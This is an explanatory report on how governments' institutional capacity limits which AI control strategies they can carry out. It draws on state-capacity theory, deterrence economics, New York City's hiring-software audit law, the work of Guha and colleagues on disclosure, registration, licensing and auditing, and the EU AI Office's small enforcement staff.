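# Institutional capacity and the control of AI: which strategies governments can carry out

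## What makes an institution thick or thin

Institutional capacity is what a public body can carry out, as distinct from what the law permits or requires it to do. Governments can restrain how companies develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) through several strategies, from disclosure rules to an outright pause. Each strategy needs officials to find out what companies are doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and make them stop when it is not.

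New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a government can have a legal power but lack the capacity to use it well. The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must obtain an independent audit of the software for bias every year, publish it and notify candidates, or face civil penalties. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. The department had found one. According to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble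 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post their audits. This is a serious weakness in enforcing a disclosure law, because the department most needs to find the employers who have disclosed nothing.

### The strategies open to governments

Local Law 144 combines disclosure with audit. The main control strategies, meaning a government's ways of restraining how AI is developed or used, are these:

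- Under a disclosure rule, companies must publish or report information about their AI systems.
- Under registration, companies must notify the state of a model or service, whether or not anyone then reviews it.
- In state testing, a public body runs its own tests on a model.
- In an audit, someone outside the company examines its systems or conduct.
- Under licensing, nobody may develop or sell a product until the state approves it.
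- Through input controls, the state restricts what developers need in order to build AI, above all advanced chips.
- In a pause, developers halt some kind of AI development for a time.

Disclosure needs somebody who can check what companies report, even though it sounds as though companies do all the work. In August 2026, City & State New York (2026) reported on a state audit of how New York City oversees its own use of AI. One criticism was that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office answered that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Both statements can be true, since a longer list doesn't show whether agencies left any tools out.

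### Where the idea of thickness comes from

Writers on AI governance have not agreed on a definition of a "thick" institution, but older work in sociology, political science and economic geography contains the elements of one.

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two things that people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrated the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone's head off provided the person is at hand, and who has difficulty getting at people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are the reverse case. Their leaders cannot behead anyone, but their tax offices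 can take a share of almost everybody's income at source. Crossing the two kinds of power gives four ideal types, with historical cases that roughly fit:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tend towards it |

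Despotic and infrastructural power are independent, so a government does not extend its reach simply by giving itself more sweeping powers. Mann suspected that gaining despotic power could even reduce infrastructural power. He thought this had probably happened to some extent in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, neither of which mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

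Mann also added the qualification that democracies with great infrastructural power are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. This matters for large AI companies, because a state that can tax every wage may still struggle to learn what goes on inside its largest firms. Better techniques do not necessarily help. The ones Mann lists, such as literacy, standard measures and fast communication, are available to society at large and need not change the balance between a state and those it governs. Similarly, better tools for analysing AI models would not necessarily strengthen a regulator's position if developers had those tools too.

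Mann wrote about whole states over five thousand years, while the political scientist Francis Fukuyama worked closer to the level of the single agency. In 2004, Fukuyama distinguished the scope of a state, the range of functions it takes on, from its strength, its ability to plan policies and enforce laws. A parliament can widen the state's scope quickly by passing an AI act, but strength takes longer to build. Fukuyama observed in *The Imperative of State-Building* (2004) that resources, people and technology can move from one country to another, but that public institutions that work well also require habits of mind.

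Nine years later, *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama 2013) proposed judging any government body on capacity and autonomy. Capacity here means resources and the professional training of staff. Autonomy is the discretion that politicians leave to officials, and a body has more of it when its instructions are fewer and more general. Officials with too little autonomy face orders that they cannot reconcile, as when politicians tell a state-owned utility to recover its costs, serve the poor and offer business efficient prices. Officials with too much start to set their own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did before the two world wars.

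Fukuyama argues that the right amount of autonomy depends on capacity. Trained professionals do better work with discretion, while an agency full of incompetent political appointees needs tight rules. A government that gives wide discretion to an AI agency with hardly any engineers may therefore get worse decisions than it would with detailed rules. Fukuyama drew his curves of this relationship as hypotheses and had no data to fit them to.

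The journal *Governance* published a set of mostly critical replies. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) picked out a common complaint, that Fukuyama looks too much at governments and ignores governance by private actors. The complaint is a strong one for AI, where private auditors and the developers themselves may do much of the checking. So a definition has to cover the connections between bodies as well as what each has inside it.

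The word "thickness" originally described those connections. The geographers Ash Amin and Nigel Thrift introduced "institutional thickness" in 1994 to explain why some regions hold on to industry and grow. Ferrario (2007), in *"Institutional Thickness" and Local Economic Development*, sets out their four elements. The first, a strong presence of varied local organisations, is the only one that concerns numbers. The others are frequent contact among the organisations, a power structure or coalition that spreads costs and restrains rogue behaviour, and a shared sense of working on a common project.

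Institutional thickness has a mixed record as a theory of success. Ferrario cites research on North East England, which remained poor despite its well-developed institutions, and on the Swiss watch industry, whose craft institutions came to obstruct change. The M4 corridor in southern England prospered without institutional thickness. The concept is useful for describing how organisations connect, but strong connections do not guarantee success.

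### Six components

These sources support a working definition in which a thick institution combines expertise, resources, formal authority, independence, durability and working links to other bodies. A thin institution lacks several of these, whatever its formal mandate. Much of the AI-specific content comes from *Foundations for the future* (2021), in which the policy researcher Charlotte Stix sets out how governments might design new AI agencies.

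Expertise means staff who understand the technology well enough to judge what companies tell them. An agency has it when one of its engineers can read a developer's test report and notice that the test could not have detected the danger in question. Outside panels can add to this knowledge, but Stix doubts they can replace it, because staff still have to know what to ask them.

Resources are staff, money and, for AI, computing power. An agency with its own computing power can rerun a developer's test instead of taking the result on trust. Stix warns that if a regulator has no technical infrastructure, companies can become its only source on what is technically possible and can shape the rules to suit their interests.

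Formal authority means the powers the law gives an institution. An inspector with strong authority can demand internal test results a company decided not to publish, while one with weak authority sees only public material or whatever the company chooses to hand over. Stix treats the power to punish as a separate matter, which a legislature may prefer to give to another institution.

Independence is a body's freedom to reach and publish findings without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. A testing body is independent if it can publish a bad result about a model its own government has just bought. Independence can also erode without anyone giving an order. Stix points out that whoever supplies the information or frames the question can influence the answer, even inadvertently.

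Durability is the ability to outlast changes of government and political fashion. A body with a statute and a multi-year budget can keep checking a developer's promises after the minister who obtained them has left office. Stix mentions governments' attempts to add a commissioner for future generations, most of which failed after a short time. But institutions are hard to change once they exist, and one that suits today's AI may be a poor fit for what follows.

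Links are working connections to courts, auditors and other regulators. One such link worked under New York's hiring law, where a state office could examine the city department's enforcement and publish what it found. Links can also make up for what an institution lacks. In Stix's example, an investigator that did not write the rules may have to keep drawing on the expertise of those who did.

Strength in one component does not make up for weakness in another. The New York department could seek penalties only against employers it had caught, so weak detection limited the value of its legal powers. Thickness also depends on whom the institution regulates. Fukuyama, drawing on the political scientist Joel Migdal, argues that two states with equal regulatory capacity can get unequal results because one society is better organised to resist. An agency thick enough to supervise small employers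 may be too thin to supervise the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Capacity also varies within a single state. Fukuyama cites a study of more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies and points to "islands of excellence" among them, which national indices of capacity would miss. A rich, well-run country can still have a thin AI regulator.

### Why many bodies do not make a thick system

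Governments have created many AI bodies and declarations. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that their number has itself become a problem internationally. Researchers had already counted eighty-four documents of AI ethics principles by 2019. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Summit statements from Seoul and Paris followed, then a United Nations scientific panel and a global dialogue, and then the New Delhi Declaration, which eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted in 2026. None of these bodies has authority over the others, and a company or state that dislikes one forum can turn to another.

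Floridi calls the result normative inflation. When governments issue more declarations and enforcement does not grow, each declaration changes less behaviour, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank issues more currency and output does not grow. The title refers to "crying wolf", but unlike the wolf that Aesop's shepherd boy lied about, the risks in the declarations are real, and people learn that nobody will act on the warning.

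Some non-binding texts do lead to law, as decades of data protection guidelines did in Europe. Floridi offers four signs for telling such a text from one that merely takes the place of law:

- it has a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- it prepares for a binding instrument on a stated timetable;
- it assigns responsibilities to identifiable actors;
- it sets up some monitoring or reporting.

By Floridi's classification, the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts all take the place of law. The OECD's AI principles are arguably the only exception, because the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, already had a peer review system to attach them to.

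The description is more convincing than the causal claim. Floridi does not measure whether later declarations influenced companies less than earlier ones. The evidence for the causal claim is research on repeated warnings and the history of the technology industry's voluntary codes between 2004 and 2019. That history ended in binding European law, so a defender of soft rules could cite it against the claim. Floridi answers that Europe had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, which international AI governance mostly lacks.

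An older argument, associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, is that overlapping bodies can adapt better than a single hierarchy. Floridi replies that they adapt better when they share monitoring and graduated sanctions. That is close to what Amin and Thrift meant by a coalition that restrains rogue behaviour, which the international AI field lacks even though it has the organisations.

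Floridi would replace further declarations with a body or coordinated group of bodies that has a clear mandate, can combine different kinds of knowledge, and can impose credible consequences. The EU's AI Act, which the EU's AI Office helps to enforce, provides the legal framework for such consequences, but Floridi calls the Act's enforcement record uncertain.

### Capacity and will

Floridi writes that people who watch declarations go unenforced conclude that the system lacks "either the capacity or the will" to act. From outside, a lack of capacity and a lack of will look alike. A regulator that issues no fines may have no investigators, or its minister may not want it to issue any. Floridi adds that a vague declaration looks the same whether governments failed to agree on anything stronger or powerful actors worked to keep it weak.

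Fukuyama's discussion of taxation shows how to distinguish a government's capacity from its will. The United States raised far more in tax during the two world wars than in peacetime, so the lower peacetime figure reflects a choice about the size of government, not an inability to collect more. Low activity is therefore poor evidence of low capacity. Better evidence comes from times when a government badly wanted something done. If officials had orders, money and legal powers and still could not do it, they lacked capacity, but if they succeeded, the earlier inaction was a matter of will.

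Judging by the published accounts, the New York case seems to involve both limited capacity and low priority. Difficulty in spotting undisclosed AI is a capacity problem, but the state auditors found 17 possible breaches, so an office that looked harder could have found at least some of them. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), faulted how complaints were handled and how accurate compliance reviews were. Either poor skills or low priority could have caused those faults.

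A lack of will and a lack of capacity need different remedies. Hiring engineers does not help an agency whose government does not want it to act, and even a determined government needs time to hire them. Fukuyama thinks that no country can raise the professionalism of its public service quickly. Over time, though, a lack of will turns into a lack of capacity, because a government with no interest in supervising AI will not pay for people who can do it, and a later government that wants to supervise AI will have to start without them.

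## How capacity limits the choice of control strategy

A government with no staff able to supervise AI must still choose a control strategy, and a shortage of staff makes some strategies fail sooner than others. Several general arguments from economics and political science help predict which ones. Because these arguments don't come from AI policy, each needs testing against real cases.

### Deterrence and the size of the staff

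In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a calculation. Someone who weighs costs against benefits keeps to a rule only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

p × F > G

The rule deters a breach only if p is greater than G ÷ F, where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the fine and G is the gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with a yearly turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act, which caps fines for large developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of turnover. If the company gains €120 million by skipping a required round of safety tests and releasing a model early, the chance of detection must exceed 10 percent for the maximum fine to outweigh the gain on average.

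That chance depends heavily on how many staff the regulator has. Suppose it has 30 investigators and a full investigation occupies six of them for a year, so it can complete five a year. It oversees 20 companies with four major duties each, or 80 duties in total. If it picks which duties to investigate at random, the chance that it looks into the skipped tests is 5 in 80, or about 6 percent. If investigators can prove only half of the real breaches they look into, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The company then skips the tests, because it expects to lose €37.5 million and gain €120 million.

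To raise the chance to 10 percent, the regulator would need 96 investigators. Parliament could instead keep the staff at 30 and raise the fine to 9.6 percent of turnover. In theory, the two changes have the same effect, and amending a figure in a statute is far easier than finding 66 more people who understand AI.

The formula leaves out several things. Regulators do not pick cases at random, one tip from an employee can lead investigators straight to the breach, and companies also obey rules to protect their reputation. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, cites mixed evidence on whether rules work without enforcement. Disclosure rules for hedge funds brought benefits even without a regulator enforcing them, because the investors who read the disclosures were sophisticated. But new international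 accounting standards brought benefits mainly in places that stepped up enforcement at the same time.

American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and those who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. In one sample that Guha and colleagues describe, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. This fits the formula if p is the probability that a breach is both found and punished, since finding breaches doesn't deter anyone if officials never impose the fine.

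### Private harm, state abuse and subversion

Deterrence theory accounts for the harm that companies do, but officials with more power also have more opportunities to misuse it. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) puts both kinds of harm into one framework. It calls harm by private parties "disorder", which covers fraud, accidents and monopoly pricing as well as theft. It calls harm by the state and its agents "dictatorship", a term broad enough to include a regulator who helps established firms keep out competitors.

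The *institutional possibility frontier* is a curve showing the smallest losses from disorder that a society can achieve at each level of losses from state abuse. With state abuse on the horizontal axis and disorder on the vertical, the curve slopes downwards because a more powerful state can suppress more disorder. Djankov and colleagues assume that it flattens because each further increase in power reduces disorder by less. The efficient choice is the point on the curve where the two losses have the smallest total. If s is the loss from state abuse and d(s) is the smallest achievable loss from disorder at that level, this point is where d′(s) = −1, meaning that a small increase in losses from abuse would reduce losses from disorder by the same amount.

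Four forms of control lie along the frontier, in order of increasing state power. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works:

| Form of control | What it would mean for AI | Loss from disorder | Loss from state abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | Customers leave developers with bad safety records | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Private litigation | People whom a model harms sue its developer | 30 | 8 | 38 |
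| Regulation | An agency sets rules, inspects and fines | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| State ownership | The government develops the models | 10 | 40 | 50 |

With these numbers, regulation is best. But if the agency's staff knew much less than the companies do and hoped to work for them later, regulation might leave a loss of 28 from disorder and 20 from abuse, a total of 48. Litigation would then be the better choice, even though the courts had not improved. This is how capacity limits the choice of strategy. Djankov and colleagues therefore do not separate a law from its enforcement, and treat it as the mixture of disorder and abuse that results when real officials apply it.

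"The New Comparative Economics" calls the position of the whole frontier *civic capital*, which is roughly a society's ability to get its members to cooperate. In the paper's example, Sweden has enough civic capital to get decent results from either laissez-faire or socialism, while property in Albania would be insecure even under a perfect balance between the two. Civic capital depends on factors such as education, inequality and the efficiency of tax collection. Some of these respond to policy over the medium term, but a government deciding how to control business has to take civic capital as given.

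Each sector can also have its own frontier, which matters more for AI than the comparison between countries. Djankov and colleagues note that private parties can do more harm when the scale of production and the pace of interaction rise, which pushes the frontier outwards and changes its slope. So a country that supervises its banks well may face much worse options with AI. However, nobody has measured such a frontier for AI, so the framework is useful for organising an argument about strategy but not for settling it.

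*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) examines one cause of bad enforcement, which it calls subversion. This includes bribing or intimidating judges and regulators, and delaying cases for years. The paper studies the United States between 1887 and 1917, when regulatory agencies took over much of the control of business from the courts. Before that, people injured by a railway or factory had to sue, often against a company with better lawyers and friends among the judges. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

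Liability is easy to subvert because it relies on large, infrequent payments, and a company facing one enormous judgment has a strong incentive to spend heavily on escaping it. Rules about precautions, such as fitting a guard to a machine, carry smaller penalties that are less worth fighting. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that the right strategy depends on how much order a country already has. Where companies can easily subvert justice, it may be best to have no rules, since rules would only add the cost of evading them. Regulation is a better fit for countries in the middle of the range, and liability for those where justice is hardest to subvert. The published version, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), also allows for combining litigation with regulation.

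Raising the fine costs a regulator little, but subversion makes it less effective. Suppose the invented company can spend €100 million on a legal campaign that halves the chance of the €1.2 billion fine surviving appeal. Being caught then costs it €700 million on average, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 10 to 17 percent. A larger fine makes the campaign an even better investment. For this reason, Glaeser and Shleifer think that rare but very high penalties seldom work. An AI regulator with few staff might deter more with modest fines for breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing test report, than with one huge fine that it has to defend in court for years.

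*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* points out that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither courts nor agencies are always better. The history of the American courts shows in detail how they failed, but this does not prove that an agency facing the same companies will do better. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, nevertheless argues that regulation is so common around the world mainly because courts settle disputes slowly and unpredictably.

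The regulation of hiring software gives some support to this view. Guha and colleagues explain that a rejected applicant who sues over a biased algorithm may have to prove that a less discriminatory one would have served the employer equally well, while the company shields its system as a trade secret. An audit rule such as New York City's moves part of that burden to the employer. But the city needs an office that can enforce the rule, and the state Comptroller found that the city hardly had such an office.

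### What the regulator can observe

A government that has settled on regulation still has to decide what the rules should specify. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three types:

- A technology rule prescribes equipment or methods, for example a particular filter on a chimney.
- A performance rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the company.
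- A management rule requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Food processors work under rules of this type when they have to identify the points where contamination could enter and monitor them.

If a regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost, a performance rule lets each company find its cheapest way of complying. If results are hard to measure but the companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all, a technology rule works because inspectors can see whether the required equipment, such as a filter, is installed. Where results are hard to measure and companies differ, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management rules.

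Frontier AI seems to belong in that last group. Guha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to quantify a property like catastrophic risk, so there is little to base a performance rule on. Developers also change their methods too quickly for a technology rule to stay useful. Cybersecurity already uses the recommended approach in SOC 2, a certification that checks whether a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them, without prescribing a technical standard. Guha and colleagues expect this approach to adapt better to new technology but doubt it would make compliance cheaper.

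Management rules appeal to governments with little capacity because the company does the analysis. Relying on them is risky, though, because officials still have to tell serious plans from those written for show. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared American factories in states that did and did not require plans for reducing toxic chemicals, and found that factories required to plan cut their releases by more. Bennear could measure this because factories already reported their releases in pounds. AI has few comparable measures, so a regulator could collect safety plans for years without learning whether they prevented any harm.

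### Asking too much too soon

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that a badly chosen strategy can also damage existing capacity, which the arguments so far have treated as fixed at the moment of choice. They study development projects, many of which gave weak public bodies the laws and organisation charts of strong ones. They call the result *isomorphic mimicry*, after harmless animals that gain protection by looking like dangerous ones. An agency may satisfy everyone who checks for a statute, a website and a strategy document without carrying out any inspections.

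Their other term is *premature load bearing*, which means that an organisation takes on a task before it is strong enough, as when builders open a bridge before the concrete has set. The load depends partly on how much people gain by cheating. In customs data from Kenya and Pakistan, the share that officers actually collected rose with the official tariff on a product only up to a point, because at high rates importers had more reason to evade the duty or pay someone to overlook it. Once evasion becomes normal, officers learn to work around the rules, and a later government inherits officers with those habits.

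Something similar could happen at an AI agency that has to approve every model within 90 days but only has enough staff to examine a tenth of them. Its reviewers would soon learn to approve applications based on their formatting.

In 2020, an executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. This seemingly simple task was close to a test of their capacity. Guha and colleagues report that an earlier inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year, and that at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses published a list. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Large agencies did better than small ones, as the theory predicts.

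The same episode also provides evidence against the theory. Academic researchers noticed that the facial scanning system was missing from the public inventory, and by August 2024 it was listed there. Taking on demanding work can therefore strengthen an institution if outsiders can see the failures and officials have room to correct them. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would accept that, since they advise starting with small problems, learning from mistakes and expanding. They disagree with reformers who pass the complete law first and expect capacity to follow.

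### Four AI strategies compared

Guha and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to apply such questions to AI. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in the United States. For each strategy, they consider whether the necessary technical methods exist, whether the executive branch could carry it out, whether it would reduce the harm that prompted it, and which other goals it would damage. They mostly leave political feasibility aside, so their article concerns capacity more than political will.

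*Disclosure* requires the agency to decide what to ask for as well as check the answers. Deciding what to ask for is hard if the agency knows little about what companies are building. Disclosure works best when readers understand the information, can act on it and can trust it. Company accounts meet these conditions fairly well, because analysts interpret them, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Food labels meet them less well. American agencies stopped randomly sampling food, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

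Guha and colleagues would have AI developers disclose test results rather than details of how they built their models. Meta trained its Galactica model on curated scientific papers, for instance, but the model still produced false science. A buyer who knew only about the training data would have wrongly concluded that the model was reliable.

*Registration* requires an agency to define which models must be registered and to find those whose developers don't register them. A definition based on capability is hard to apply because a model can gain abilities after release, through further training, better instructions or connection to other software. A developer might also adjust a model so that it keeps an ability but fails the test that would require registration. A definition based on size or computing power is easier to administer but goes out of date as smaller models improve. If the definition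 is too broad, the staff receive more filings than they can handle and miss the dangerous models.

According to the article, a register still has two good uses. It identifies each model, so officials can tell whether five accident reports concern one system or five. Officials could also use it to make developers register their safety tests before running them, as medical researchers register trials, which would make it harder to publish only flattering results.

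*Licensing* demands the most capacity of the four strategies. An agency has to decide in advance what counts as safe, without knowing how a general-purpose model will be used. Car regulators can reproduce common accidents in a crash test, but there is no equivalent test for a model that writes contracts, code and medical advice. Developers also update models often, so the agency needs a rule for when an update requires a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, has begun to approve some planned updates in advance, but those devices have narrow purposes. Foreign developers of general-purpose models could also avoid an American licence.

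The article's main objection to licensing is that it could reduce competition. Large companies can afford to get a licence, but small ones may not be able to, so a strict system could work as a partial ban that protects incumbents. A defender of licensing could answer that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models anyway. That answer holds if only frontier models need a licence, but it weakens as the agency extends the requirement to other models. Guha and colleagues suggest that governments first try regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing environments where companies and officials can learn together before products go on general sale.

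*Auditing* moves the technical work to outside experts, but only if they have standards to apply, access to the system and no reason to please the company. Standards take time to develop. US government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and visa posts and airports didn't start collecting all ten prints until 2008. Without precise standards, auditors disagree. Health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on whether to cite a major violation, although training and peer review later made inspectors more consistent.

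Who pays the auditor also matters. Randomised trials have found that environmental auditors report more truthfully when they are paid from public funds than when the audited company pays them. The early record in hiring software was poor. The vendor HireVue advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have restricted the audit's scope and let people read it only after they signed a confidentiality agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions for its own auditors and lobbied for the New York City law that made audits compulsory.

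### What Guha and colleagues recommend

The article starts from the premise that companies know far more about the risks than the government does. It therefore puts incident reporting first, with developers and users telling the government when AI causes harm or nearly does. Aviation and medicine have long had such systems. Next it proposes third-party audits under a public overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to set standards for the auditors of public companies and inspect their work. It also proposes rules against conflicts of interest, such as paying auditors from a common pool and forbidding them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

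Guha and colleagues oppose creating a single new AI agency. At least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI, and a new one would have to divide the work with them while competing for the same scarce engineers. They also warn legislators against writing principles such as "fairness" into law without defining them, because companies would then make the hard choices.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, is too optimistic in claiming that incident reporting and supervised audits would let the government learn about risks and verify claims "without drastically increasing its capacity". Incident reports share the weakness of other disclosures, which is that many organisations don't report when they face no penalty, as the clinical trial database shows. The PCAOB is a good model for supervised audits, since research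 suggests that its inspections improve audits, but a government that copies it has to build a substantial regulator. In 2022 the PCAOB inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed over 800 audits, and it expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of them.

The article appeared in December 2024, and much of it reflects the debate of 2023. Several of its premises have changed since:

- It found no agency well placed to audit AI. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute now test frontier models, though testing a few models is a much smaller task than auditing an industry.
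- It counted 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The site has since passed two million, which strengthens the warning about broad registers and hardly affects a register of frontier models.
- It doubted that language models added much to the bioweapons information already on Wikipedia. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The case for controlling the models themselves is now stronger than the article allows.
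- Incident reporting was only a proposal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 made it a duty for large developers.

The scarcity of public staff who can judge a developer's claims remains, and most of the article's argument depends on that.

### What each strategy requires

Guha and colleagues observe that the usual labels don't show how much a rule demands. A register becomes a licensing system if officials have to approve each entry, and a disclosure rule works as a ban if hardly anyone can afford to comply. The table therefore groups strategies by what officials have to do. Its rows on disclosure, registration, licensing and audit draw largely on their analysis, and the other three rows extend the same reasoning.

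| Strategy | Expertise | Resources | Formal authority | Independence | Durability | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Knowing what to ask and spotting false answers | Few staff to collect reports, many more to check them | Power to demand reports and punish false ones | Freedom to name companies that mislead | Years of comparable reports | Analysts, researchers and courts that use the reports |
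| Registration | Drawing the line around risky models and moving it | A database, and staff to find unregistered models | Power to stop the use of unregistered models | Resistance to lobbying over where the line goes | Records that outlast any one model | Other agencies and foreign registers |
| State testing | Engineers who can match the developer's own | Computing power and competitive salaries | Access to models before release | Freedom to publish bad results | New tests after each major update | Developers, security agencies and outside scientists |
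| Audit | Setting standards and judging auditors | Inspectors to check the auditors' work | Power to open company records and bar bad auditors | Auditors whose income does not depend on pleasing the company | Time for a profession to develop | Standards bodies and audit firms |
| Licensing | Judging safety before all the uses are known | Enough reviewers to decide on time | Power to refuse, suspend and revoke | Resistance to applicants and ministers who want a quick approval | Supervision for as long as the product is in use | Sector regulators, courts and foreign licensing bodies |
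| Input controls | Knowing which chips matter and what could replace them | Customs officers and investigators at home and abroad | Control over sales and exports | Resistance to chip makers and to bargaining in trade talks | Regular revision as chips improve | Allied governments, manufacturers and cloud companies |
| Pause | Recognising forbidden training and deciding when it may resume | Monitoring of every large computing site | Power to halt training | Willingness to rule against the country's own leading companies | Holding firm while the reward for cheating grows | Other governments that accept inspection |

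The strategies also differ in what happens when an institution lacks the capacity to carry them out. A weak disclosure agency publishes unreliable reports, and companies carry on much as before. A weak licensing agency either delays products it can't assess or approves them without a proper review. If it approves them, customers and courts may treat the licence as evidence of safety, and the public can end up less cautious than it would have been with no licence.

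## The EU AI Office: binding rules and a small enforcement unit

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), binding powers over the companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. When the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

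Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

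### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers run from mild to severe, and each has its own article in the Act:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers do not settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
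3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.
4. Under Article 101, it can impose a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer can also be fined for obstructing the process. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and can fine the company if it still doesn't respond.

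These steps make very different demands on the staff. A few lawyers can draft a request for information. An evaluation needs computing power to run the tests and engineers who can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed or played down. An order to withdraw a model needs evidence strong enough to survive a challenge in the EU's courts. An institution with few technical staff can therefore request information but may be unable to evaluate the model. The Commission can still fine a developer for refusing to answer, because it doesn't need engineers to prove that the developer didn't reply.

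### How many people work on it

Counts of the staff differ slightly. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She replied no later than June 2026, so Stan's figure of 36 is more recent. People may have left, or the two counts may differ in whether they include contractors and vacant posts.

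Either figure is an improvement on the earlier count by Axel Voss, a German MEP, of about 85 staff in the whole Office, with only around 30 working on the AI Act. Voss argued that the Office needed more than 200. It also had trouble filling senior posts. More than 100 days after it was set up, it had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It has since appointed an adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two employees had left for the UK's AI institute, which started with more than twice the AI Office's funding.

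In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article about the letter, predicts that a team of 36 will act selectively and mostly on complaints, so a company's main risk is being reported. It considers systematic enforcement realistic once the team reaches even half of the requested size. The article gives no calculation for that threshold, but its prediction of selective enforcement based mostly on complaints fits what the deterrence formula implies for such a small team.

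The Office seems to have planned for this. Alongside the new powers it opened three reporting channels:

- a complaint tool for the public;
- a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model and think its developer is breaking the rules;
- a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers.

Tips can make up for some of the missing investigators, but only where somebody recognises a breach and is willing to report it.

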